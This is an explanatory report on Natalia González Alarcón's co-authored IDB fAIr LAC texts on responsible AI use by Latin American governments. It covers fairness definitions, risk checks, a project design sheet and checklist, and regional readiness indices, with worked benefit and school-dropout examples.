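# Natalia González Alarcón's IDB reports on AI use by Latin American governments

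## Who wrote the reports and what they cover

Natalia González Alarcón is an economist and a former manager of fAIr LAC, the programme through which the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) promotes responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America and the Caribbean. The IDB lends to governments in the region and advises them. She co-wrote two texts for fAIr LAC on what those governments should do about AI. The first, Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues' *fAIr LAC* (2020), is a four-author technical note that describes the difficulties AI raises for the region and lays out the bank's plan. The second, Hermosilla, González Alarcón and colleagues' *Responsible use of AI for public policy* (2021), is a manual for officials who plan and run public projects that use AI.

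González Alarcón wrote both texts with Cristina Pombo and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos. Marcelo Cabrol also co-wrote the note, and María Hermosilla, Gabriela Denis and Claudio Aracena co-wrote the manual. The views in each text therefore belong to all its authors. Pombo headed the digital and data cluster in the bank's Social Sector and led fAIr LAC from there, according to Big Data Forum's speaker profile, *Cristina Pombo Rivera*.

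### González Alarcón's career

González Alarcón has two degrees in economics from the Universidad de Los Andes in Colombia and a master's in public policy from Georgetown University. As an adviser to Colombia's National Planning Department, she coordinated the design and implementation of the national policy on productive development. She then worked on automation and the future of work as a fellow at New America, a US think tank. The IDB's *Natalia González Alarcón*, which seems to be the oldest of her biographies at the bank, describes her as a consultant to fAIr LAC. A later version, the IDB's English page *Natalia González Alarcón*, describes her as the programme's former manager and a research fellow at The GovLab, a centre at New York University, and adds a fellowship at the World Economic Forum on how governments buy AI. Neither page has a date, so the order of her posts is clearer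 than the years she held them.

She later moved to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. A biography in the IDB's *Gobernarte 2025* describes her as the coordinator of UNESCO's work on ethics and AI in Latin America, which includes helping governments apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. She was still doing this work in March 2026, when she coordinated a course on AI for public servants in Paraguay and took part in consultations on Panama's readiness for AI, according to a collaborator's web page, *News & Updates*. César Rosales became general coordinator of fAIr LAC at the IDB's innovation laboratory, according to an author profile, the Elcano Royal Institute's *César Rosales*.

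González Alarcón's solo publications are short, but they show her own opinions better than the group texts can. In a blog post for the IDB, she asked who was evaluating all the AI that hospitals and companies had adopted during the pandemic. Her main example was LAURA, a Brazilian AI system for health care, which the IDB and the firm Eticas Consulting audited in 2021 after its makers volunteered. The auditors found that users understood and liked the system, and that its privacy policy was thorough. They also found that the makers told users too little about the model's limits, and that it predicted less well for younger women, even though most of the younger patients were women. González Alarcón concluded that audits should be required for any system that directly affects people's welfare. One audit of a willing company can't show how common such gaps are, but this one did find a weakness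 that would have been hard to spot from the outside.

In her slides for a November 2024 talk, *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica*, González Alarcón argued that AI is a social conversation, not a technical one. She listed four common stories that she wanted to combat: that the effects of AI are some way off, that the subject is too complex for anyone but technicians, that talking about regulation means opposing innovation, and that users are to blame for harms she would attribute to platforms and developers.

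### fAIr LAC and the two texts

The IDB launched fAIr LAC in 2019. According to the IDB's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean*, it designed the programme with C Minds, a Mexico-based technology policy organisation, and a group of regional experts. By December 2019 the programme had three local hubs, in Uruguay, Costa Rica and the Mexican state of Jalisco. It started with social services, which in the 2020 note means education, health, social protection, employment, social security, and gender and diversity.

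Inequality was the reason for that choice. In the note's Spanish edition, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, Cabrol, González and colleagues call the region the most unequal on the planet and hope that better services will narrow the gaps. They also worry that AI could widen them, for example if mass-produced technology becomes the solution for the poor while personal attention stays a privilege of the rich.

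The Spanish and English editions are the same work, although Cabrol is listed first on the Spanish title page and Pombo first in the IDB's catalogue. The 47-page note, which the IDB issued on 30 January 2020, explains why the bank started the fAIr LAC programme and what it intends to do with it. Roughly the first half explains what AI is and sorts the challenges into eight groups. Most of the rest is a plan for the programme, with a network of experts, pilot projects, guides and standards.

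Cabrol and colleagues based the note on published literature and on workshops with specialists, including the programme's sixteen-member advisory group. They did not survey the AI systems that Latin American governments were using in 2020. Their best-known cases come from elsewhere: a recruitment tool that Amazon tried out, commercial face recognition, and scores for the risk that an offender will reoffend. The only incident they take from a government in the region is a leak of Mexico's voter roll, which was a storage mistake and involved no AI. The note is therefore decent evidence of what informed people in the region were worried about, but not of how often those worries came true. The IDB's landscape report with C Minds, a separate work by other authors, comes closer to an inventory, with snapshots of twelve countries.

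The manual is 96 pages long and is available in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In its catalogue entry, *Responsible use of AI for public policy* (2021), the IDB classifies it as learning material and marks it as peer reviewed. Hermosilla and colleagues wrote it for policymakers and their technical teams, especially the people who design a project and then lead its execution and monitoring.

Its annexes are forms to fill in. On the first, the IDB's *Annex 1. Project Design and Feasibility Sheet* (2022), an official must describe the problem, whom it affects and how many people that is before answering anything about software. Another, *Anexo 3. Lista de verificación para el director del proyecto* (2022), is a checklist for the project director, whom the authors identify as responsible for the decisions.

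Both texts came out of one IDB operation. A procurement notice for the IDB's *Manual de IA responsable* gives the project's full name, which includes the phrase "Efficient and Individualized Provision of Social Services for All". Other fAIr LAC publications had different authors. For instance, César Rosales, César Buenadicha and Tetsuro Narita wrote the IDB's guide for start-ups, *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*, which appeared four months before the manual.

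Neither text is a study of social protection, which covers cash transfers, pensions and other support for people in need. The note only includes it in a list of sectors. Cabrol and colleagues' examples of how AI could improve people's welfare are reducing medical errors, adapting lessons to each pupil and matching jobseekers with vacancies. The bank's subject terms for the manual include health and children but not social protection. An official in charge of a welfare programme can use both texts, but will have to adapt advice from other fields.

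### What the authors count as AI

The note uses the definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards for its members. The OECD defines an AI system as a computer system that works towards goals set by people, making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. These systems can have different degrees of autonomy.

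The OECD draws this as a loop. In an invented example, an education ministry wants to know which pupils are likely to leave school early. People or machines can collect the raw data, which are attendance records and teachers' reports. An algorithm builds a model of how those data relate to dropping out, and the model gives each pupil a risk score. Based on the score, a social worker visits the family or a program sends a letter. The pupil's situation changes, and the next round of data reflects the change. The process counts as an AI system even if people both collect the data and act on the scores.

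The definition applies regardless of how a model works internally. It includes symbolic AI, in which people write logical rules and the computer reasons from them. This approach dominated from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, then declined because of the cost of coding ever more rules. The definition also includes the approach that replaced it, in which a system learns patterns from data without explicit instructions. Cabrol and colleagues attribute that revival to better methods for training neural networks, mass data collection and faster processors.

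For the analysis of risk, though, they narrowed the field to machine learning, on the ground that it had become popular and had the most to offer social services. An annex describes three ways in which a machine can learn:

- In supervised learning the algorithm studies past cases whose outcome is known, such as pupils who did or did not drop out, and learns to predict the outcome for new ones.
- In unsupervised learning there are no known outcomes, and the algorithm looks for structure, for example groups of similar cases.
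- In reinforcement learning the algorithm tries out actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts.

A benefits agency can do a good deal of harm with a badly written, hand-coded rule. If that rule is part of a symbolic system, the system falls under the note's definition, but the note's technical warnings are limited to training data and model fitting, so they would not help anyone find the fault. The note's broader questions, such as whether the system is necessary and who answers for it, would still apply.

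### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision takes effect without anyone approving it. With decision support, the software produces a score, a ranking or a suggestion, and an official decides. Lawyers and managers care about the difference because they can hold that official responsible.

Cabrol and colleagues cover both systems that support decisions and systems that make them automatically. They reason that a model produces information, which an official may adopt as a recommendation or the system may have permission to act on by itself, starting an intermediate or final step. Either way, the information can change what happens to a citizen. This report uses "algorithmic decision system" for the whole range. Hermosilla and colleagues emphasize support systems in the manual's summary, but also mention automatic decision-making tools there.

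The broad view looks right, because having a person make the final decision guarantees less than one might think. The note cites a 2019 study by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which drew on published research, interviews with public servants and discussions with experts. Some officials ignored the software, and others combined its output with their own common sense, which has its own biases. Because of this and the limits of AI where the stakes are high, the note tentatively suggests that AI might serve only as one more piece of information to consider. That would keep a person responsible but, as the Nesta study gives reason to expect, would not make the decisions fair.

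### The five OECD principles

Besides the definition, fAIr LAC adopted the OECD's five ethical principles of May 2019, which the G20 group of large economies also adopted a month later.

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, and reduce inequality.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, privacy and non-discrimination among them.
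3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to contest the result.
4. Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly even under misuse or bad conditions, and its operators should be able to trace its data and decisions.
5. Accountability: the people and organisations behind a system answer for its working and for the other four principles.

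Cabrol and colleagues name six countries in the region that had signed up: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru. Chile, an OECD member since 2010, belongs on the list too. Cabrol and colleagues judged that hardly anyone in the region had begun to apply the specific recommendations, and they chose to concentrate on what goes wrong when someone tries. The note therefore has two pages on principles and about ten on challenges.

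### A text from before the language models

Cabrol and colleagues wrote that all AI applications up to then were narrow AI, meaning systems that learn to do a single task. They contrasted this with general AI, which would apply its learning to different tasks with creativity and a consciousness of its own, and reported that most experts thought it was many years away, if it ever came. This was a fair description in January 2020, but it is out of date now that one language model can draft a letter, summarise a file, translate it and write the code for a database.

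Public bodies in the region have started to use such models. One project in the IDB's *Gobernarte 2025* is an Argentine assistant that lets teachers and school managers ask questions about their data in ordinary language, with generative AI for the deeper analysis. The 2020 note does not anticipate this kind of tool. It assumes that an agency trains a model for one purpose, on data it can inspect. An agency that rents a general model from a company may never see the training data, so the note's advice to check the data for past discrimination is hard to follow.

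Concerns about who really makes decisions have also changed. The officials in the Nesta study trusted the software too little. In a later project document on generative AI in government, IDB staff worried that officials would rely on it too much and stop paying attention to their own work. They had found no research on how generative AI affects public officials' behaviour.

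## Checking capacity and risks before adopting AI

To use AI in a public service, an agency needs data it can combine and people who can judge what a model does with that data. In 2020, Cabrol and colleagues thought much of the region was short of both. Governments had digitised many social services, but in fragmented systems, and had little or no data on poor rural areas. They also had too few AI specialists and too few other staff who could work alongside an AI system.

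To show what was at stake, the note cites a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy, and reports that Latin America would capture only 5.4% of it. This seems to be a misreading. The 5.4% is probably the increase in Latin America's own GDP, since the figures beside it, 26% for China and 14.5% for North America, are increases in each economy's own GDP. The region would still trail both.

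The broader diagnosis comes from the 2019 Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights produced with Canada's International Development Research Centre. Cabrol and colleagues took three shortfalls from it:

- Policy: the region had no coherent approach to AI and no settled ethical standards, although Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina were working on strategies.
- Capacity: some companies and academics worked on AI, but the knowledge had not spread through the economy, and its use in the public sector was unclear.
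- Resources: unlike Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, countries in the region had not brought public and private money together with their technical and academic expertise to create AI centres.

### How far the gaps have closed

All of that describes 2019. A newer measure is the Latin American AI index (ILIA), which Chile's national AI centre compiles with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 countries. The regional averages, out of 100, were 47.73 for data, 45.95 for infrastructure and 37.32 for skills.

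The average data score had been 35.7 a year earlier, though part of the rise may come from changes in the underlying source. Countries had improved at managing and governing their data, but availability had stalled, with 15 of the 19 below 50 points. The old complaint still holds in a narrower form, because the data often exist but people who want to build something with them can't get them.

Soto and colleagues found that scores for basic AI literacy were almost twice those for professional training and four times those for specialised talent. Only six of the 19 countries taught AI in schools, and only eight had doctoral programmes in it. Both numbers had risen quickly by the 2026 edition, in which 11 of 20 countries had AI in the school curriculum and 14 offered doctorates, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

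Computing power is the most unevenly distributed resource. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). This may matter less to a welfare agency than the figure suggests, because the agency can rent computing power from abroad, but it can't rent internet connections for its applicants. In the 2025 index, about 64% of households had internet access and 38.7% had a computer.

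Nine of the 19 countries had a national AI strategy in 2025. A year later, TeleSemana put the share at 85% of 20 countries, though some of this large increase may come from a different way of counting. Only Brazil and Colombia had given their strategies a budget. Most governments in the region have therefore addressed the policy gap by writing a strategy, but the shortage of resources has changed little.

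An official should be careful with these scores. They rate whole countries, so a ministry in high-scoring Chile can still have very poor records. They are also partly relative, because the index measures countries against the top mark. The average for skills fell in 2025, even though countries had made progress on several of its components, because Costa Rica did so well that it raised the top mark.

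### Whether the problem needs AI

Cabrol and colleagues sort the challenges into eight groups. An official would meet them in roughly this order: digital capacity, policy framing, infrastructure and security, data, model development, use, accountability, and effects on society.

The note puts policy questions before technical ones. It borrows the term "technological solutionism" from the writer Evgeny Morozov for the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself, without suitable policy. An AI system produces information, but somebody still has to design the intervention, and more information will do little good for some problems. The note therefore recommends that an agency analyse necessity and proportionality each time it considers AI, meaning whether the problem needs AI and whether the benefit justifies the risk to people's rights. The agency should consider that risk, how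 many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are.

All three considerations concern proportionality, not whether AI is necessary. To judge necessity, an official has to compare AI with the best option that doesn't use it. Suppose an agency wants to find old people who qualify for a pension but have never claimed it. If it has reliable records of age and income, a database query will find them, and a predictive model would only add mistakes. If the income records are missing for half the villages, a model might help, but sending someone to those villages might also work.

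The authors also warn against starting a project from the technology instead of the social problem, and say that even a necessary, working system can do harm if the policy response is wrong. For example, a ministry may accurately predict which pupils are about to leave school, then send their parents a stern letter. The letter won't keep the pupils in school if they are leaving because their families need their wages. fAIr LAC also risks starting from the technology, because its planned support for AI experiments and pilots will attract proposals that start from AI.

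### Security, data and training

In 2016, the electoral roll of Mexico's National Electoral Institute, with information on about 94 million people, was on a storage service without a password. Cabrol and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks are not unique to AI, but AI exposes more of citizens' personal data as it spreads through digital services. The other security risk they describe, the adversarial attack, concerns AI directly. Someone changes an input so slightly that a person would barely notice, and the model misclassifies it. An attacker could, for example, make a phone's face recognition accept a stranger as the owner.

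Data can also cause harm without an attack, for example when it reflects past discrimination. In 2015 Amazon experimented with a model for recommending job candidates and trained it on ten years of its own hiring. Each CV was labelled 1 if the company had accepted the candidate and 0 if it had rejected them. The technology industry had mostly hired men, so the model learned that pattern and consistently recommended a higher proportion of men.

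Training data can also be imbalanced, with too few examples of some groups. The note cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial face recognition systems trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces. The error rate was 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can hide such a gap. If a system is wrong about 2% of urban applicants and 30% of rural ones, and a tenth of applicants are rural, its overall error rate is only 4.8%. This kind of failure is likely in the region because data on poor rural areas are scarce.

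Developers can correct imbalance by collecting more cases from the missing group or adjusting the sampling before training. But more of Amazon's hiring records would not have helped, because the labels recorded the unfair decisions.

Developers can then spoil good data during training. The note describes several such errors:

- Information leakage happens when developers test a model on cases it has already learned from. The authors compare it to sitting an exam with the answers in hand: the mark is high and proves nothing.
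- An overfitted model has learned its training cases so closely that it does badly on new ones. An underfitted model is too simple to learn anything useful. Either can happen for one group within the population while the model works for the rest.
- A model also ages, because the world changes after training. By mid-2020, for example, the pandemic would have left a model of household income trained on 2019 data badly out of date.

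Officials who can't read code can still ask for test results, broken down by group, on cases that the developers kept out of training. They can also ask who will repeat the test next year.

### Biased output and unequal impact

The note distinguishes two harms that appear once a system is in use. Unfair algorithmic bias is systematic error in the system's output that treats certain groups or individuals unfairly. Unequal impact is a heavier burden on some people caused by the way an agency uses the system, and it can occur even when the output has no bias. The note gives the example of software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Even if the software satisfies a chosen definition of fairness, its effects can build up for certain groups and keep them marginalized.

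In a hypothetical case, an agency uses an AI model to rank applicants for a benefit, and the model makes no errors. The agency then gives those it selects three days to confirm online, and people without internet access lose their places. Auditors could examine the model and find nothing wrong, and retraining it would not help. The agency would have to change the deadline or let people confirm by phone or in person.

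### Two measures of fairness in conflict

An agency needs a definition of fairness before it can call an output unfair, and Cabrol and colleagues offer three. Demographic parity requires that the same proportion of each group receive the good result. Equality of opportunity requires that equally qualified people have the same chance of that result, regardless of group. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's result stay the same if only their gender, race or other protected trait changes. In a footnote, they add a fourth definition, which leaves the protected trait out of the model, but warn that it gives no way to evaluate the result.

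The first two can conflict even when the model is perfect. For example, 1,000 people might apply for 480 benefit places. Of the 600 urban applicants, 300 are eligible, as are 300 of the 400 rural applicants. The ranking is perfectly accurate, so every place goes to an eligible person.

| | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Places for urban applicants | 288 | 240 |
| Places for rural applicants | 192 | 240 |
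| Urban applicants selected | 48% | 40% |
| Rural applicants selected | 48% | 60% |
| Eligible urban applicants reached | 96% | 80% |
| Eligible rural applicants reached | 64% | 80% |
| Eligible people left out | 12 urban, 108 rural | 60 urban, 60 rural |

When only eligible people get places, a group's selection rate is the share of its eligible members who get places multiplied by the share of the group that is eligible. Half of the urban applicants and three quarters of the rural applicants are eligible, so the agency cannot select both groups at the same rate and also reach the same share of eligible people in each, even with better data or a better algorithm.

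Cabrol and colleagues argue that the right definition of bias depends on the context. Ideas of justice vary with culture, and a society may decide to favour a group for a time to make up for past discrimination. They call for open discussion because an agency can't reduce bias until it has agreed on a definition.

This is right, but an agency can settle more than they suggest before the debate starts. If it trusts its eligibility test, equality of opportunity is a much better measure here than parity. Drawing lots among the 600 eligible people, regardless of where they live, would on average produce the second column of the table. Parity would require separate quotas for urban and rural applicants. If the budget grew to 600 places, every eligible person would get one, which would be hard to object to, yet parity would still fail because 50% of urban and 75% of rural applicants would be selected.

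Parity becomes more attractive when the agency has reason to distrust its own labels. Amazon's records would have listed many capable women as unqualified, so giving equal chances to everyone listed as qualified would have repeated the old injustice. "Context" in this case means how the agency measured eligibility and whom that measure tends to miss.

Open debate also has a weakness, because it can favor the larger group. In the example, parity gives urban applicants 48 more places, and they outnumber rural applicants by three to two. If everyone argued for their own interest, parity could win even though it leaves out 108 eligible rural people. An online consultation would favor urban applicants even more. The note doesn't specify who should take part in such a debate or who decides when it ends in disagreement.

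### Answering for a decision and explaining it

Cabrol and colleagues found no clear answer in law to who is responsible if an algorithm decides the order in which a hospital treats emergency patients and one of them dies waiting. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agency rents its software from a company that runs and maintains it, because the agency then sees only the results. They want legal frameworks for liability and money set aside for compensation, and they ask how the people affected could contest a result. They also worry about privacy, because innovation moves so quickly that a society may not ask where the limits should be until it is too late to set them.

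Contesting a decision requires some understanding of it. The note defines interpretability as the ability to trace cause and effect in a system in both directions: why it made a particular prediction, and what would happen if an input or a setting changed. It defines explainability more broadly, as the ability to understand in human terms how a model works, given its inputs and outputs. It then makes the puzzling claim that the two are, in general, inversely related.

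That doesn't follow from their definitions, and they give no evidence for it. By those definitions, the two qualities would usually increase or decrease together. If a scorecard adds two points for each child and three for a dirt floor, anyone can trace a result, predict the effect of a change and explain the scorecard to an applicant. All three are difficult with a neural network that has millions of parameters.

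The trade-off usually cited is instead between interpretability and accuracy, because complex models often predict better but are harder to follow. The claim may refer to this trade-off, or it may mean that people most need separate explanations when a model is hard to interpret. The second point is true, but it concerns the need for explanations, not their quality. Read literally, the claim could lead an official to give up traceable decisions unnecessarily in order to explain them to the public. Even the usual trade-off is only a tendency. With a few dozen well-chosen variables, a simple model sometimes does nearly as well as a complex one, so an official can ask a supplier to build both and report the difference in accuracy.

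### Effects beyond the agency

The last group covers indirect effects on society. Automation changes which jobs exist and which skills people need. AI markets also tend towards monopoly because a slightly better product attracts more users, whose data improve it further and widen its lead. To counter this, the authors suggest open data, collaborative projects and shared arrangements for managing data. Latam-GPT, an open language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, is one such project. Soto and colleagues report that more than 40 institutions had signed agreements to contribute. Relying on agreements limits how much text the project can gather, as TeleSemana notes, and the region's lack of specific rules on text and data mining adds legal risk.

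The note also includes officials' behaviour in this group. Ideally, officials would combine a system's results with their professional judgement, but the Nesta study found that some ignore the results and others follow them selectively. To explain why some officials ignore results, Cabrol and colleagues cite research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", which found that after seeing a mistake, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person, even when the algorithm has predicted better. Selective use is harder to detect because the agency appears to be using the system. An official who accepts a score when it agrees with a hunch and overrules it when it doesn't is still deciding by hunch, but can cite the score as a reason whenever the two agree.

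With generative AI, the known failures mostly involve officials relying on it too much. The IDB's 2024 project document *Maximizing the development effectiveness of generative AI in the public sector* describes a Peruvian congressman who presented draft laws copied from ChatGPT, including a phrase in which the program identified itself as an AI language model. In Brazil, a judge came under investigation for citing case law that ChatGPT had made up. The document also includes successful uses, such as a Colombian judge who relied on a correct answer from ChatGPT about a child's right to free therapy. One likely reason for the contrast with Nesta's findings is that a finished draft saves an official work, while a risk score adds something to consider.

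A few anecdotes can't show how common either habit is, so the bank planned experiments in at least two countries, each with at least 80 public servants from one institution. Participants first write texts, such as replies to citizens, without help. The researchers then randomly assign them to continue alone, to receive sound suggestions from an AI system, or to receive biased and incorrect ones. The last group is the most informative because it can show how often officials pass on errors they should have caught. In later rounds, the researchers take the AI away and then compare the effects of short training, reminders, a warning about disciplinary action and no intervention.

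The design suits the question, but the minimum numbers are small. Eighty people in three arms is about 27 per arm. If the researchers split the two arms with AI among the four final conditions, each condition would have about 13 people, enough to detect only a large effect even though everyone completes several tasks.

Meanwhile, agencies are adopting AI. According to Soto and colleagues, Chile's development agency, Corfo, tried a prototype that checked 295 funding applications for inconsistencies in minutes, and its staff now work from results the software has already processed. Corfo's project manager reports that reviews which took days now take hours, but he gives no figure for how often staff disagree with the software or how often they are right when they do.

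## Planning and running a public AI project

To deal with many of these risks, Hermosilla and colleagues have an official fill in a ten-part design and feasibility sheet and discuss it at a workshop before anyone builds a model. If the project goes ahead, its director works through a checklist that also covers the period after the system is in use.

The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy wrote the original sheet before the manual existed. GobLab UAI, the public innovation laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, later updated it with Carnegie Mellon University and Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey, according to the IDB.

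### The design and feasibility sheet

The most important rule, in the part on objectives, is that a project's objective should be a measurable change in the problem, not a technical solution such as a predictive model. The model's output has to improve an action that somebody can carry out.

In a hypothetical project, an education authority has 10,000 pupils, 800 of whom are likely to leave school early this year, and money for 500 tutoring places. Someone has proposed an AI system to flag the pupils at risk.

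After naming the project and the organisation, the official describes the problem as 800 pupils leaving, rather than as the lack of a prediction system. The official then explains why the problem is a priority and lists any similar AI projects elsewhere. The next step is a pre-feasibility check of whether the authority can act on the problem, alone or with other agencies, whether it has the staff and money, and whether the data are good enough to change what it does now. For example, if many pupils leave because the last bus goes at two o'clock, the authority needs the transport department more than a model.

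The official then chooses no more than three objectives and writes down the limits on each, such as budget, law or political will. "Cut the number of leavers from 800 to 700" would be an acceptable objective. "Build a model that is 90% accurate" would break the rule. It is also a bad target, because a model that never flags anyone would be right about 9,200 of the 10,000 pupils, which makes it 92% accurate.

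The best part of the sheet covers actions. For each action, the official states who carries it out, on whom, through what channel and how often someone decides to do it. In the dropout project, school tutors might teach the selected pupils twice a week, with places allocated once a year before classes start. That timing rules out some models, such as one that needs first-term marks, because it would produce its list of pupils too late.

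The next step is data mapping. For each source, the official records what it contains, how detailed it is, how it is updated and stored, who is in charge of it, and whether an identifier links it to other sources. Data from outside the organization may need a legal agreement. The authority might find that each school keeps attendance in its own spreadsheet, with no common pupil number. The official is also asked what data they would ideally like, and the examples include CCTV, phone records and DNA. It is odd to ask this two pages before the ethical questions, and an education authority has no good reason to want pupils' DNA when allocating tutoring.

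For each analysis, the official states its type and purpose, the action it will inform and how it will be validated. The suggested validation methods include historical data and a randomised trial. Historical data can show whether the model would have picked the pupils who left school, but finding out whether tutoring would have kept them there requires a trial.

The ethical and legal part has five headings:

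- Proportionality: whether AI is the right way to solve the problem, what alternatives the official has considered, and what harm the project might do.
- Social licence: whether the people affected would accept this use of their data, along with its legal basis and their means of correcting or deleting records.
- Transparency: who should know about the project, how they can contact the institution, and whether it must explain the analysis.
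- Discrimination and equity: existing inequalities, groups that need protection, and likely biases in the data.
- Accountability: who provides information, who is responsible if the system is wrong, and what monitoring and staff training are in place.

The question of whether AI is proportionate to the problem comes too late, in the ninth part. By then an official has already mapped the data and chosen an analysis, and is unlikely to conclude that a simpler method, such as a phone call to each family, would have been enough. It would be better to answer this question straight after describing the problem.

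Last, the official names the team. It normally includes the people in charge of the data, the computer systems and the problem being addressed, plus specialists in analytics, law and communications.

### What the dropout alert would achieve

Suppose that 40% of the pupils the model flags are truly at risk. The authority gives all 500 places to flagged pupils.

| | Random choice | The model | A perfect list |
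|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk pupils who get tutoring | 40 | 200 | 500 |
| Places for pupils who would have stayed anyway | 460 | 300 | 0 |
| At-risk pupils left out | 760 | 600 | 300 |

The model identifies five times as many at-risk pupils as random selection would, although most of the pupils it flags are not at risk. With only 500 places, even a perfect list would leave out 300 at-risk pupils.

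None of this shows that tutoring works, and if it doesn't, neither way of choosing pupils will prevent any dropouts. If tutoring persuades one at-risk pupil in five to stay, choosing pupils with the model prevents 40 dropouts, while choosing at random prevents 8. The pupils who are easiest to identify may also be the hardest to keep in school, so the authority can't safely assume the success rate of an older programme that chose its pupils differently.

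The authority could use a lottery to test whether tutoring works. The model would flag 1,000 pupils instead of 500, and the authority would draw lots for the 500 tutoring places. If 35% of the longer list are at risk, tutoring would reach about 175 of them, 25 fewer than before. But the authority could then compare two similar groups of 500 at the end of the year, one tutored and one not. If tutoring does keep one in five at-risk pupils in school, the trial would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect, so a second year would help.

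The total of 200 also doesn't show which pupils the model misses. Suppose half of the 800 at-risk pupils attend rural schools with poor records, and the model finds 160 of the urban pupils and 40 of the rural ones. The success rate among flagged pupils is still 40%, but an at-risk urban pupil is four times as likely to get help.

On the sheet, officials state whether they think the people affected would find the use of data acceptable, and whether those people would approve if they learned about it. Officials can answer yes to both without consulting any families. Asking parents at a few schools would provide much better evidence, and their answers may depend on details. Parents might welcome the use of attendance records to offer tutoring but object if a welfare inspector could see the same list, even if the law allows both. They may also worry about the "at risk" label, since a teacher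 who sees it may start to expect less of the pupil.

### The feasibility workshop

The official completes the first five parts of the sheet and submits them at least three days before the workshop. The IDB's workshop slides, *What to do before the workshop begins?*, are a template that organisers can change. The template allots 10 minutes to an introduction, 5 to the problem, 15 to how the institution responds now, 30 to the proposed solution and 30 to the data.

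Five minutes is enough for the problem if the official has filled in the form properly. Time spent on the current response is worthwhile because people who propose AI often know little about the procedure it would change. One slide includes a question every such project should have to answer: what action does the system trigger once it is running? For the dropout alert, a good answer is that the head teacher offers each pupil on the list a tutoring place within a week, while saying only that the head teacher receives the list is a poor answer.

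Participants also classify the system by its task, such as recognition, prediction or personalisation, and discuss ethical risks, implementation risks and social licence. But the timed agenda sets aside no time for those risks, so participants will probably discuss them only in whatever time is left at the end. Afterwards the team completes the data table, looks for outside databases and identifies the project's essential actions.

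### The project director's checklist

The checklist follows the manual's "AI life cycle", from design to accountability. The decisions in this table come from the IDB, and the signs of failure are examples from the dropout project.

| Stage | What the director decides or arranges | How failure might show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The definition of the problem, its cost, and a commitment from senior managers | Tutors first hear of the project when a list arrives |
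| Data | Whether the target variable is useful, how to fill gaps, which variables to drop | The model predicts who will move house, because the records count transfers as dropouts |
| Modelling | Which model the institution can afford to run, judged on equity as well as performance | The model finds far fewer rural pupils than urban ones |
| Use and monitoring | Training, a user manual, feedback, correction of errors, money for upkeep | Tutors stop opening the list, or it gets worse and nobody notices |
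| Accountability | Plain-language information, regular reports on impact, replies to individuals | A mother asks why her son is on the list and nobody can tell her |

The target variable, which is what the model learns to predict, deserves more attention than the single line it gets. It is often a stand-in for what the institution cares about. A director who knows how schools fill in their records may quickly spot a problem with how transfers are recorded that a data scientist could miss for months. The director also has to record what the project gains and loses from each decision to fill in or discard data, so that an auditor can check those decisions later.

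The director is responsible for the decisions at every stage and must confirm each time that the technical team has finished its checklist. This makes responsibility clear enough within the project. For people outside it, the sheet has a blank line to show who is responsible if the system is wrong, and a careful official would enter a specific post instead of a department.

The director must set up simple procedures to fix mistakes that affect users. These could work well for a pupil with a wrong attendance record, but they would do little for the 600 at-risk pupils whom the model left out, because their families don't know there was a list and so wouldn't know to complain. The authority would have to look for these pupils itself, by checking at the end of the year which of the pupils who left school the model had missed.

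The checklist also has no item on ending a project. The director may adjust the problem definition, the objectives or the plan, but the project always continues to the next stage. Clavijo (2026) addresses this better in *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, a newer guide for ECLAC. In this guide, officials agree on a main measure of success and on go/no-go criteria during the first of three phases, before they develop anything. Teams that already have a prototype under way still complete the first phase's checklist, and they return to that phase if they can't tick every box.

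Clavijo divides the work into ten steps. The first includes asking whether a simpler or cheaper solution exists and how far the institution can tolerate errors and answers that vary from one run to the next. This tolerance matters for generative AI, which the guide covers. The last phase includes monitoring the model for drift (the technical name for its ageing) and retraining it. The IDB's checklist has only general items on monitoring and improvement.

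The IDB's older sheet is still stronger on actions, because the official has to name who will act, and on whom, before choosing an analysis. Clavijo's opening worksheet goes from the problem to a picture of the AI product, such as an app or a chatbot, and only then to whether AI is suitable. An agency could sensibly combine the IDB's table of actions with ECLAC's stopping rules.

### DART, a system in national use

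The IDB's contents list for the manual includes a section on what happened with DART. This is almost certainly the Chilean system that the IDB describes on fAIr LAC's website. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness but has no symptoms at first. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular checks. In 2016, Chile's primary care network was screening only 32.4% of them.

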